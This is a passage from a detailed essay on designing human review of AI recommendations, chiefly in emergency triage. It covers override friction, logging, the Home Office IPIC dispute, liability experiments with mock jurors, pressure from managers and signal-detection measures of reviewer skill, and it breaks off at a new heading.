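Adding steps to an action discourages people from taking it, even when it is the right one. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing two drugs that can cause dangerous bleeding when taken together. Doctors dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

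An extra step is more useful when it makes the clinician look at what may be wrong. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) randomised clinicians to different checks of the patient's identity before they placed an order. A message they only had to click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, while having to retype the patient's initials, sex and age reduced them by 40%. An "Are you sure?" box after an override resembles the click-only message, and it also implies that the nurse was wrong to disagree.

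### Required reasons

Having to explain a decision takes time and makes people think about who will read the explanation. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) used this effect to reduce unnecessary antibiotics. When doctors in some of the practices prescribed an antibiotic for an infection that antibiotics don't help, the software asked them to type a justification, which went into the patient's record. If they left the box empty, the record stated that they had given none.

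Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in the practices that used this prompt, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group. The prompt therefore accounted for roughly this much of the fall:

(23.2 − 5.2) − (24.1 − 13.1) = 7.0 percentage points

This was a good use of friction because it discouraged prescriptions that guidelines advise against. A triage screen that requires an explanation for every override would put the same pressure on nurses whose decisions may be correct. A nurse who moves a grey, sweating patient to level 2 would have to justify the change while the patient waits.

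### Bulk approval, time limits and undo

Bulk approval lets a reviewer accept many recommendations with one action. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica in 2023 that it took about ten seconds to sign off 50 claim denials. A bulk approval button has no good use at an emergency desk, because a nurse with 12 unreviewed patients after a busy period would be tempted to accept all 12 recommendations at once. Bulk changes are safer when they raise urgency, for instance if a nurse learns that several people in the waiting room breathed the same toxic smoke.

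A time limit can have the same effect as bulk approval if the AI's level becomes final when nobody responds. The busier the department, the more patients would receive a level by default, and each would look like agreement. When time runs out, the software should mark the level as unreviewed and alert the shift leader.

An undo control lets the nurse correct her own slips. People often notice these quickly. Adelman and colleagues found 6,885 occasions in one year when a clinician at their hospitals placed an order, cancelled it within ten minutes and soon re-entered it for a different patient. They estimated that about three-quarters of these were wrong-patient orders. A triage nurse who taps level 4 when she meant level 2 should be able to fix it at once without giving a reason, and she should have the same amount of time to change a level whether or not she agreed with the AI.

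Undo also has to work in whichever system holds the record. In November 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reprimanded the Home Office, which runs immigration, over a border-control system called Helios. Under the previous system, a dedicated team had corrected wrong information in real time. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), Helios users could not amend records themselves and had no dedicated way to report errors. Their instructions were to leave personal information out of any report, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. Border officers wrongly detained some people for extra checks because of inaccurate information.

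### What the log should record

If a log contains only overrides, nobody can learn much about the acceptances, which is where the missed errors are. For each patient, the software should record:

- the nurse's first level, the AI's level and the final level, with the time of each
- whether she had seen the AI's level when she chose
- how the final level came about: an individual decision, a bulk action, an expired time limit or no review
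- any reason she gave, any later change and who made it
- the version of the software

Even this log can't establish whether she examined the patient. It can show which cases deserve a closer look, but a person has to review them.

### The Home Office's tool for immigration cases

The best-documented dispute about the design of accept and reject controls concerns another Home Office system, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It recommends which immigration case an official should consider next and for what action. The Home Office describes it as a set of business rules that each include or exclude cases under certain conditions. Managers can narrow the results, which the tool lists in order of priority. An official accepts the recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not.

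The Home Office says that IPIC "is not trained", which would mean the tool is rule-based and does not use machine learning. The campaign group Privacy International calls it an AI tool. The label matters little for the design of the screen, because a form can discourage reviewers from rejecting a recommendation however the software produced it.

Privacy International obtained training materials for the tool after a year of freedom-of-information requests and a complaint to the ICO. Its analysis, *Automating the hostile environment*, identifies two differences between the controls for accepting and rejecting recommendations. Officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have longer to change a rejection to an acceptance than to change an acceptance to a rejection, although the analysis doesn't give either time limit. Privacy International asks what would stop officials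 with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping recommendations when reviewing them critically takes so much more work.

Lawyers quoted by Privacy International say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons, including for people in immigration detention. One would expect this from a screen that doesn't prompt officials for reasons.

The Home Office's reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) on one of the information requests. The Home Office says that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it encourages staff to reject one when they think the action is inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation does not by itself start the action, because a member of staff still has to enter it in the main casework systems. The department also checks its data and rules once a year using a random sample.

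These points are relevant, but they don't answer the objection about effort. Rejecting can still take longer, even when an official has no target and plenty of encouragement. The separate entry in the casework system gives someone another chance to stop, but only if that person considers the case afresh instead of copying the decision across. The separate entry might also explain the shorter period for changing an acceptance, since altering the entry in IPIC would achieve little once a colleague had acted on it. The Home Office does not give that explanation in the notice. The yearly check, as the department describes it, covers the data and the rules, not whether officials examined the cases they accepted.

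The two sides also disagree about how much is at stake. Privacy International found that the training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens to stay in the UK after Brexit. The Home Office says that IPIC never recommends whether to grant an application or bail, only which case an official should work on next. The ICO, which had read the undisclosed material, accepted this description. It also let the Home Office withhold the remaining details, on the grounds that they could help people evade immigration controls. But the ICO ruled only on what the department had to publish, not on whether its human review was adequate.

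Privacy International raised that second issue in a complaint to the ICO on 18 August 2025. The complaint covers IPIC and a tool that recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may in effect be solely automated. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, the group asked for an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office using personal data in either tool.

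No outcome appears to be public as of early December 2026. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), which the Open Rights Group published in late October, still lists IPIC among the systems that the government is trialling or using. The ICO considers that a recruitment decision may lack meaningful human involvement if a hiring manager clicks to reject a candidate because of a low automated score. Immigration enforcement is a different setting, so this doesn't predict how the regulator will decide.

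Neither the Home Office's reply nor Privacy International's analysis gives the share of recommendations that officials accept, so the case does not show whether the lopsided design affects their decisions. The prescribing studies make an effect likely. The Home Office could measure it by having some offices ask for a short reason whether officials accept or override a recommendation, then comparing decisions there with those in other offices.

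### Making dangerous decisions harder and safe ones easier

When a screen makes either accepting or overriding the AI's recommendation easier, the simplest remedy is to make both equally easy. This is a good start for triage, but some decisions deserve a pause. The designer should choose which ones based on how much harm a wrong decision could do, not on whether the nurse agrees with the AI.

Suppose the nurse raises one patient from the AI's level 3 to level 2 and lowers another from 2 to 3. Wrongly lowering a patient's urgency is more dangerous for the patient than wrongly raising it, but a screen based only on whether she agrees with the AI would require the same explanation for both overrides. A better screen would let her raise a patient's urgency with one tap but require a short reason before she lowers it, in addition to the second clinician's agreement that is already required.

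The same principle applies when the nurse and the AI agree. Suppose both choose level 3 for a woman with a pulse of 118. A pulse that high is a reason to reconsider the level, so the screen should have the nurse explain why level 3 is safe. If 20 patients a day prompted this question and each answer took five seconds, the nurse would spend less than two minutes a day answering.

Sometimes she can't yet choose a level, perhaps because a relative is on the way with a list of medicines or the patient is too distressed to answer. A screen that offers only levels makes her guess, and the AI's answer is the easiest guess available. A "cannot judge yet" button would extend the earlier "not sure yet" option to these patients, with the same interim level and ten-minute limit, and put the patient's name on a reassessment list. If nobody had reassessed the patient when the time ran out, the shift leader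 would get a message. With 5% of arrivals in this group and three minutes for each reassessment, the department would need:

240 × 0.05 × 3 = 36 minutes a day

Nurses could also use the button to put off hard decisions. The department should watch for a rise in the share of cases in which they press it, which may mean the desk needs more staff.

This arrangement is a proposal. No trial cited here has compared a triage screen that adds friction based on danger with one that adds it based on disagreement. The prescribing trials support only parts of the argument, namely that extra effort changes what clinicians do and that it can delay treatment when it is in the wrong place.

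If raising urgency is easy, nurses will do it more often, and some of those patients will take places that others need more. An overcrowded department may reasonably want the nurse to give a short reason for raising a patient from 3 to 2 as well, provided that she gives it after the change takes effect.

### Learning from overrides without discouraging them

Hospitals have a good reason to ask nurses why they override a recommendation. Without an explanation, the people who configure the software can't tell whether a nurse noticed the patient's colour, knew about a missing medicine or misread the pulse. If the Home Office collects reasons for rejections to improve its rules, that is a sensible aim.

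But a compulsory text box is a poor way to achieve it. A nurse who wants to reach the next patient may type "clinical judgement" or a full stop, and the department gets a full column of data with nothing in it. She may also get irritated and start accepting levels that she would otherwise have changed. A short list of coded reasons is quicker and easier to count:

- looks more unwell than the measurements suggest
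- medicine or condition missing from the record
- measurement wrong or out of date
- getting worse, or a relative is worried
- less urgent than the AI's level, with the reason visible on examination
- other, with optional text

Codes can produce useless data too, if nurses always tap the first one. Each week, a senior nurse should compare a few of the coded reasons with the patients' notes.

When a nurse raises a patient's urgency, the queue should update at once, without waiting for her reason. The software can ask for a reason code when she finishes with the patient or at the next quiet moment, and the new level stands even if she never answers. Memory fades over a shift, so an hour is probably a sensible limit for asking. When she lowers a patient's urgency, she should give the reason first, because the patient is safe at the more urgent level while she does so.

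Override reasons, however good, say nothing about the errors that nurses accepted. In the example department, suppose nurses change 24 levels a day and correct half of the AI's 7.2 under-triage errors. The other 3.6 are among the 216 levels they accepted. A senior nurse who checked ten randomly chosen acceptances a day would find about five of these errors a month:

10 × (3.6 ÷ 216) × 30 = 5

That is a low yield for 300 checks, so the department should also check every case in which a nurse accepted the recommendation and the patient later needed intensive care or emergency surgery. The random sample is still useful because it includes patients whose illness never led to such an obvious outcome. Nurses also learn from it that the department is interested in how they accept recommendations, not only in how they override them.

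### One screen in two versions

The table compares two designs for the example department. Version A preselects the AI's level and requires a typed explanation for any change. Version B has five equal buttons with none preselected and uses coded reasons. After the nurse chooses a level, it shows the AI's level only if that is more urgent than the nurse's. The times in seconds are illustrative and count only tapping and typing, not examining the patient or reading the evidence panel.

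| What the nurse does | Steps in version A | Seconds | Steps in version B | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with level 3 | Taps "Accept" | 1 | Taps 3, saves | 3 |
| Chooses 2 when the AI recommends 3 | Opens "Change", picks 2, types a reason, confirms | 25 | Taps 2, saves; picks a coded reason later | 3, plus 5 later |
| Chooses 3 when the AI recommends 2 | Opens "Change", picks 3, types a reason, confirms | 25 | Taps 3, saves; taps "keep 3", picks a coded reason, asks for a second clinician | 10 |
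| Cannot judge yet | No such option | – | Taps "cannot judge yet", saves | 3 |

In version A, moving the grey, sweating patient to level 2 takes 25 times as long as leaving him at level 3. When 18 patients arrive per hour and the nurse has only 50 seconds per patient for everything besides measurements and routine typing, the form would take up half of that time. In version B, she can move him to level 2 as quickly as she can accept the AI's recommendation.

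Version B takes longer for each acceptance, which is where the complaint about extra clicks has most force. Over a day, though, the shorter overrides nearly make up for it. If nurses accept 216 levels, raise 12 and lower 12:

Version A: 216 × 1 + 24 × 25 = 816 seconds

Version B: 216 × 3 + 12 × 8 + 12 × 10 = 864 seconds

The difference is 48 seconds. These totals exclude the questions about danger signs, the reassessments and the second clinician's time. At five minutes for each lowered level, the second clinician would need about an hour a day, which is by far the largest use of staff time in version B. A department that can't spare that hour could start by requiring a second clinician only when the level is lowered to 4 or 5.

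## Making disagreement safe for the reviewer

Even when an override takes one tap, a nurse may accept a triage level she doubts because she expects trouble if she changes it. She may worry about a lawsuit, a complaint to her licensing body, or a talk with her manager about her figures. The hospital controls some of these consequences and can support her if she faces the others.

### Four outcomes and who gets the blame

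| Nurse's decision | AI's level | Result | Where the blame is likely to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Right | The patient gets the right level | Nobody looks for any |
| Follows | Wrong | The AI's error stands | To the nurse, who can at least point out that the software chose the same level, and sometimes to the hospital or manufacturer |
| Overrides | Right | The nurse introduces an error | To the nurse alone, with the correct level she rejected on record |
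| Overrides | Wrong | The nurse corrects an error | To nobody, but she may get no credit, because the harm never happened |

These are a nurse's reasonable expectations, not rules of law. They explain why a cautious person might follow a recommendation that she doubts. Suppose the AI recommends level 3 for the grey, sweating patient and the nurse suspects level 2. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, F the blame she expects for following a wrong recommendation, and V the blame for overriding a right one. Overriding exposes her to less blame only if:

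p × F > (1 − p) × V, which means p > V ÷ (V + F)

If a reviewer is blamed three times as much for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly following it, she has to be more than 75% sure that the AI is wrong before overriding is safer for her. The blame for an unnecessary upgrade can be large even though the upgrade does little harm, because a colleague may complain about the wasted bed that same afternoon. If she wrongly follows the AI and the patient later collapses on a ward, nobody may ever connect the collapse with the triage desk.

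If a missed emergency does ten times as much harm to the patient as an unnecessary upgrade, an override is worthwhile for the patient whenever p is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. Between 9% and 75%, an override would be better for the patient but worse for the nurse. The weights are invented, but whenever V is larger than F, a nurse who thinks only of blame will accept some levels that she believes are probably wrong.

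### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein and colleagues measured part of this difference in an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists whose patients were suing them. One radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI. The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

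| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but participants judged it much more harshly when the AI had been right. Sharing the mistake with the AI helped the radiologist little, and the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. Sharing it helped more when participants also knew the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "nothing abnormal" results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks people often assume AI is almost infallible, and says those who learn otherwise have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. A hospital that measures its software's error rates in a silent trial therefore has figures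 that could later help defend its nurses.

The closest equivalent at a triage desk is a nurse who wrongly lowers a patient from the AI's level 2 to level 3. Fear of lawsuits should make nurses more likely to accept the AI's urgent levels, which adds to over-triage. That fear gives them much less reason to accept a level that is too low, since half the participants still sided against the radiologist who missed the same bleed as the AI. The pressure to accept low levels is more likely to come from colleagues and managers.

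A follow-up in Nature Health in March 2026 tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% decided that the radiologist had breached the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. This is a legal argument for having the nurse enter her own level first, because the log then shows that she formed a view and reconsidered it.

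The comparison can't show whether the benefit comes from an independent first look or just from more work. According to AJMC (2026), a medical news site, nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. Triage nurses face that situation whenever the AI under-triages a patient.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, says that radiologists risk too much by disagreeing with AI, and that patients then suffer unnecessary tests and anxiety. Legal scholars found similar evidence in an earlier experiment, which asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. They concluded that following the advice is probably legally safer than many doctors think, even when the treatment is unusual, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

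People who read a short description may judge differently from a jury that has sat through a trial. Most malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them. But lawyers base settlement amounts partly on what they expect a jury would think, so these attitudes can matter even in cases that never reach court.

### How the AI's role affects clinicians

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, report on Shared CAIRE, a project led from York that examined what different kinds of AI support do to the clinician. Experienced diabetes and obstetrics clinicians held mock consultations with actors. They had to decide, for example, whether to start a patient on insulin or advise a caesarean section. The researchers simulated the AI and gave it one of five roles, with a sixth arrangement that had no AI:

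- a recommendation with little to support it, which they consider the most common design
- information such as risk figures, without a recommendation
- a recommendation with supporting information
- two versions in which an AI talked with the patient.

Each clinician worked through three cases with three of the six arrangements, chosen at random. They generally preferred information without a recommendation. Several disliked getting a black-and-white answer to a complicated question, and one who disagreed with the AI felt less confident for the rest of the consultation. Another said they would not risk their registration with the General Medical Council, which licenses UK doctors, on the model's statistics.

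Clinicians and patient representatives broadly agreed that the clinician would be liable if the patient came to harm. Lawton and colleagues consider this correct under current UK law, whether the clinician follows the AI or rejects it. They call such a clinician a "liability sink" because the clinician absorbs liability for choices other people made when they designed, bought and installed the system.

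They also point out that AI advice is rarely absurd. A clinician who disagrees usually thinks the recommendation is poor but defensible, so if the patient comes to harm, a lawyer can ask why she rejected something reasonable. A nurse who lowers an obviously mistaken level 1 has little to explain, but one who changes a plausible 3 to a 2, or a plausible 2 to a 3, has to justify the change by what she saw, which is a good reason to record it.

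Their main proposal is that health services should use only tools that provide information until lawmakers revise product liability, the law on harm from defective products. UK law still follows a 1985 European directive that is hard to apply to AI. The European Union has since updated its rules, but the changes don't apply in the UK.

This proposal would protect clinicians, but it could leave patients worse off. The clinicians' preference for information alone doesn't show that it led them to better decisions, and in the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues it brought no measurable improvement. The MPS Foundation, which funded the project, is linked to the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, so the focus on clinicians' liability isn't surprising. Another of the proposals needs no new laws. A triage department can tell nurses in its guidance that the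 AI is not a senior colleague and explain what to do when they disagree with it.

### Who should answer for a wrong recommendation

In *Clinician in the loop* (The BMJ, May 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued that this form of oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who sees a harmless thyroid cyst that an AI tool marks as highly suspicious. If she accepts the result, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. The arrangement assumes that clinicians can reliably catch the errors of complex software while caring for patients, which the experiments on rare errors and time pressure give good reason to doubt.

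Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues made a related argument in The Lancet in June. According to a summary by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), they say human oversight reassures people more than it protects them, because clinicians work under conditions that prevent them from properly questioning the software. They propose that clinicians treat AI as one contribution to a discussion, that communities have the power to suspend harmful systems, and that the organisations that design and use the tools take on more of the liability.

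The last proposal would affect a triage nurse most directly. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that hospitals often develop their own emergency risk scores, outside medical device regulation. Such a hospital has no outside manufacturer to share the blame, and as the nurse's employer it would have to accept responsibility for its own software.

The legal scholar Nicholson Price would rely less on clinicians. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), he argues that giving doctors final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that he wants regulators to test how AI performs with minimal clinician oversight and, in the long run, to allow systems that can work where few experts are available. Such testing would also be valuable at a triage desk, because it would show how safe the software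 is when a nurse accepts every recommendation. That alone isn't a reason for a hospital to remove the nurse, who can see when a patient looks grey.

There are good reasons to keep a clinician responsible. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues say this approach is meant to provide safety while letting useful systems spread quickly. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that AI can't weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome, however accurate it becomes. Patients seem to agree. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for a specialist to oversee AI during an examination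 of the gut.

The blame formula provides another reason. If a hospital or court decided that a nurse could never be at fault for following the AI, F would be zero and V ÷ (V + F) would equal 1. A nurse who thought only of blame would then never override the AI, however ill the patient looked. Protection should therefore reduce the blame for a careful override but leave nurses responsible for accepting a level without looking at the patient.

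Sharing responsibility also carries a risk, because each party can blame the others. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls it an "accountability vacuum" when nobody has clearly assigned the duties of testing, monitoring and correcting an AI system, or when those duties exist only on paper. Professionals disagree about how to divide responsibility. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI system caused harm, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. A doctor interviewed for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* signed the treatment orders but wondered how much of the blame for wrong AI advice belonged to the developers.

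It is sensible to divide responsibility according to what each party can control. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes developers responsible for defining the system's use, documenting its limits and checking updates. Healthcare organisations are responsible for buying and testing it, training staff, monitoring results and responding to incidents, and clinicians are responsible for interpreting the output for a particular patient. If the grey, sweating man waited too long at level 3, the developer would have to show that it had disclosed that skin colour was not an input. The hospital would have to show that it had warned its nurses and given them time to look at patients, and the nurse would have to show that she had looked at him. If each duty is assigned to a named party before anything goes wrong, a failure by one party doesn't excuse another.

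Contracts can undo such a division of liability. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical Association has a framework that splits liability between physicians, developers and health systems. In it, the association criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, under which one party agrees to cover another's legal costs. Before a hospital signs a contract, its lawyers should check whether the hospital would have to pay for the vendor's mistakes.

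### Pressure from colleagues and managers

Nurses deal with colleagues and managers on every shift, whereas few triage decisions end in court. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an AI alert for sepsis in an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, realised the woman's kidneys were failing and feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them prescribed a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

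This is Hart's account, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The hospital said that it couldn't discuss the case and that AI supports its staff's judgement without replacing it. Hart never had a recommendation on a screen to reject. The alert had triggered a protocol, which a senior colleague then ordered Hart to follow, so disagreeing with the software meant disobeying a person. A policy that protects overrides should also protect staff who question orders based on an AI alert.

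Managers can also make disagreement costly through the figures they collect. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, and nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that would be less than five hours:

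20 × 24 × 0.01 = 4.8 hours

If the target applied to an average across many patients, a case manager could allow one person a longer stay but would have to make up for it with shorter stays for others.

Families of UnitedHealth members who had died sued the company that month. They allege that it used the nH Predict tool to cut off necessary care and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's predictions. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on the rules of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

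An agreement target would be harmful at a triage desk even if managers set it with good intentions, perhaps because they had read that nurses who often agreed with the AI got better results. In the example department, a nurse who sees 80 patients a shift could change only four triage levels under a 95% target. Suppose she caught every patient the AI under-triaged and changed no other levels. If the AI's under-triage errors were independent, it would make five or more in about 9% of shifts, and she would miss the target on those shifts even though all her changes were correct. The target would also leave her no room to correct over-triage.

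Productivity measures can have the same effect even if they don't mention AI. On the example department's chart of patients per hour, a nurse who contests one recommendation in ten would look about 5% slower than a colleague who contests none.

Hospital rules can also leave nurses less time to use their own judgement. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but that hospital policy required bedside staff to check each one. These checks took nurses away from patients they already knew were at high risk. The hospital's owner, Kaiser Permanente, replied that it rigorously tests its tools and that decisions remain with the care teams.

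In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a November 2026 report from the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake. The report opens with Susan, a fictional composite of several nurses, who spends a week looking for someone with the power to override the AI system that scheduled her shift. During that shift she uses at least eight kinds of AI and corrects errors in AI-written summaries.

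AI Now is openly critical of the AI industry, and the report calls AI a "marketing term". Wells and Park support the claim about missing guidance with a survey by a nurses' union and an article in Scientific American. They also held focus groups with nurses, which are good for finding problems but not for measuring how common they are. Still, a hospital can easily check whether it has Susan's problem by asking nurses on a night shift whom they would call to overrule the software.

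### What a survey of triage nurses found

Psychological safety is the belief that one can speak up or admit a mistake without being punished. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals that used the same AI triage system. Among other things, the nurses rated how safe they felt using the system, questioning it and reporting concerns about it, as well as their attitude to it and their intention to keep using it.

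Nurses who felt more psychologically safe had a more favourable attitude to the system. With the other measured factors held constant, nurses who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on attitude (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.51). Attitude was in turn strongly associated with intention to use the system (0.63). The researchers did not test a direct link between safety and intention.

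Nurses took the cross-sectional survey only once, so it can't show that feeling safe improves their attitudes. Nurses who like the system may have fewer disputes about it and so feel safer, or a good manager may improve both. The same nurses also answered all the questions at one sitting, so a tendency among some to give high ratings could strengthen the association.

In the survey of nine hospitals, nurses at the same hospital were no more alike in how safe they felt than nurses at different hospitals. The survey therefore provides no evidence that one hospital's approach made its nurses feel safer than another's, though the hospitals may have had similar policies. It also measured nurses' intention to use the AI rather than their success in contesting it, so a nurse who accepted every recommendation would score highly.

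Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals evaluate "safe-harbor" rules for nurses who follow hospital procedures in good faith when the AI turns out to be wrong. Such a rule would be fair to a nurse who examined the patient and found nothing wrong. But if it covered only nurses who had followed the AI, it would lower F without changing V, making overrides less attractive. The rule should cover careful overrides on the same terms.

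### Protections a hospital can introduce

A written policy should state that a reasoned override is not a fault, even if it later proves wrong. An override should count as reasoned if the nurse examined or questioned the patient and can name what led her to a different level, such as his colour or a missing medicine. She must be able to meet this standard in four minutes, so a coded reason on the screen is enough of a record. The policy should not excuse a nurse who lowers levels without looking at patients, or one who repeatedly gives some groups the benefit of the doubt and not others.

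A hospital policy can't bind a court or a licensing body, but the hospital can promise to pay for a nurse's legal defence, provide evidence of the software's error rates and explain in writing that it expected her to use her own judgement. It should make these promises before the system goes live, because a nurse deciding about a grey, sweating patient can't wait to find out whether her employer will support her.

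Managers should not set agreement targets for individual nurses or rank nurses by how often they override. They can still monitor overrides across the whole department, since a sudden rise may mean that an update to the AI has gone wrong. If one nurse's decisions cause concern, a senior nurse should read the cases, because a nurse with many overrides may be careless or may work the shifts when the sickest patients arrive.

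When a patient comes to harm, the department should investigate in the same way whether the nurse followed the AI or overrode it. If only overrides lead to a meeting, nurses will soon learn that following the AI is safer for them. The investigators should first see only what the nurse could have known at triage and choose a triage level themselves. They should then learn her level, the AI's level and the outcome, in that order. Otherwise they may judge her more harshly because the AI happened to be right, as the mock jurors did with the radiologists.

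Nurses also need to hear what happened to their patients. Otherwise they hear only about the overrides that led to complaints. The department could send each nurse a private weekly list of ten patients, five whose levels she changed and five whose levels she accepted, chosen at random so that good decisions appear too. She should have ten minutes of her paid shift to read it, one minute per patient. Becker and colleagues' experiments with practice cases suggest that feedback can help people notice rare targets, though the participants weren't triaging patients.

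The list should include the diagnosis and treatment as well as where the patient ended up. A man whom the nurse moved from the AI's level 3 to level 2 may go home the next day because a doctor treated him quickly. If the list recorded only "discharged", she might conclude that the AI had been right and hesitate to override it for the next similar patient.

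## Testing whether the oversight works

Nurses who feel safe disagreeing will probably override the AI more often, but more overrides don't necessarily make patients safer. The department can tell whether the review protects patients only if it knows which recommendations were wrong and how nurses responded to them.

### What the override rate hides

Suppose two nurses, Ana and Beth, each review 240 recommendations, or about three shifts' work. In each nurse's set, seven recommendations are wrong, all because they under-triage the patient. Each nurse overrides 12 recommendations.

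| | Ana | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 12 of 240 (5%) | 12 of 240 (5%) |
| Catch rate | 5 of 7 (71%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| False override rate | 7 of 233 (3.0%) | 11 of 233 (4.7%) |

A manager who saw only the override rate would think they had done equally well. Suppose, as before, that a missed emergency does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary upgrade, and that all their wrong changes were upgrades. The net benefit of each nurse's overrides is then:

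Ana: 5 × 10 − 7 = 43

Beth: 1 × 10 − 11 = −1

Patients would have been slightly better off if Beth had accepted everything.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The usual measure of skill is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

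d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A nurse who overrides right and wrong recommendations at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however many she overrides.

Ana: 0.566 − (−1.880) ≈ 2.4

Beth: −1.068 − (−1.672) ≈ 0.6

With so few errors, d′ is unstable. If Ana had caught all seven, z would be infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so five of seven becomes 5.5 of 8. The scores are then about 2.3 and 0.8. They are still uncertain, because a nurse who catches five of seven errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 92%.

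A high d′ shows that a nurse can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but not whether she overrides as readily as she should. The same paper gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how rare errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. For the example department:

(233 ÷ 7) × (1 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.3

A nurse should therefore override the AI when what she sees is at least 3.3 times as likely in an under-triaged patient as in a correctly triaged one. If an unnecessary override did as much harm as a missed under-triage, the threshold would be 33 times.

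The design of a screen can change how much evidence a reviewer needs before making a judgment without changing her accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said that the theme was present. Participants who knew more about the task performed better, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they needed. This word task is very different from triage, but a department that compares two screens should still count missed emergencies and unnecessary upgrades separately.

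### The 5% rule

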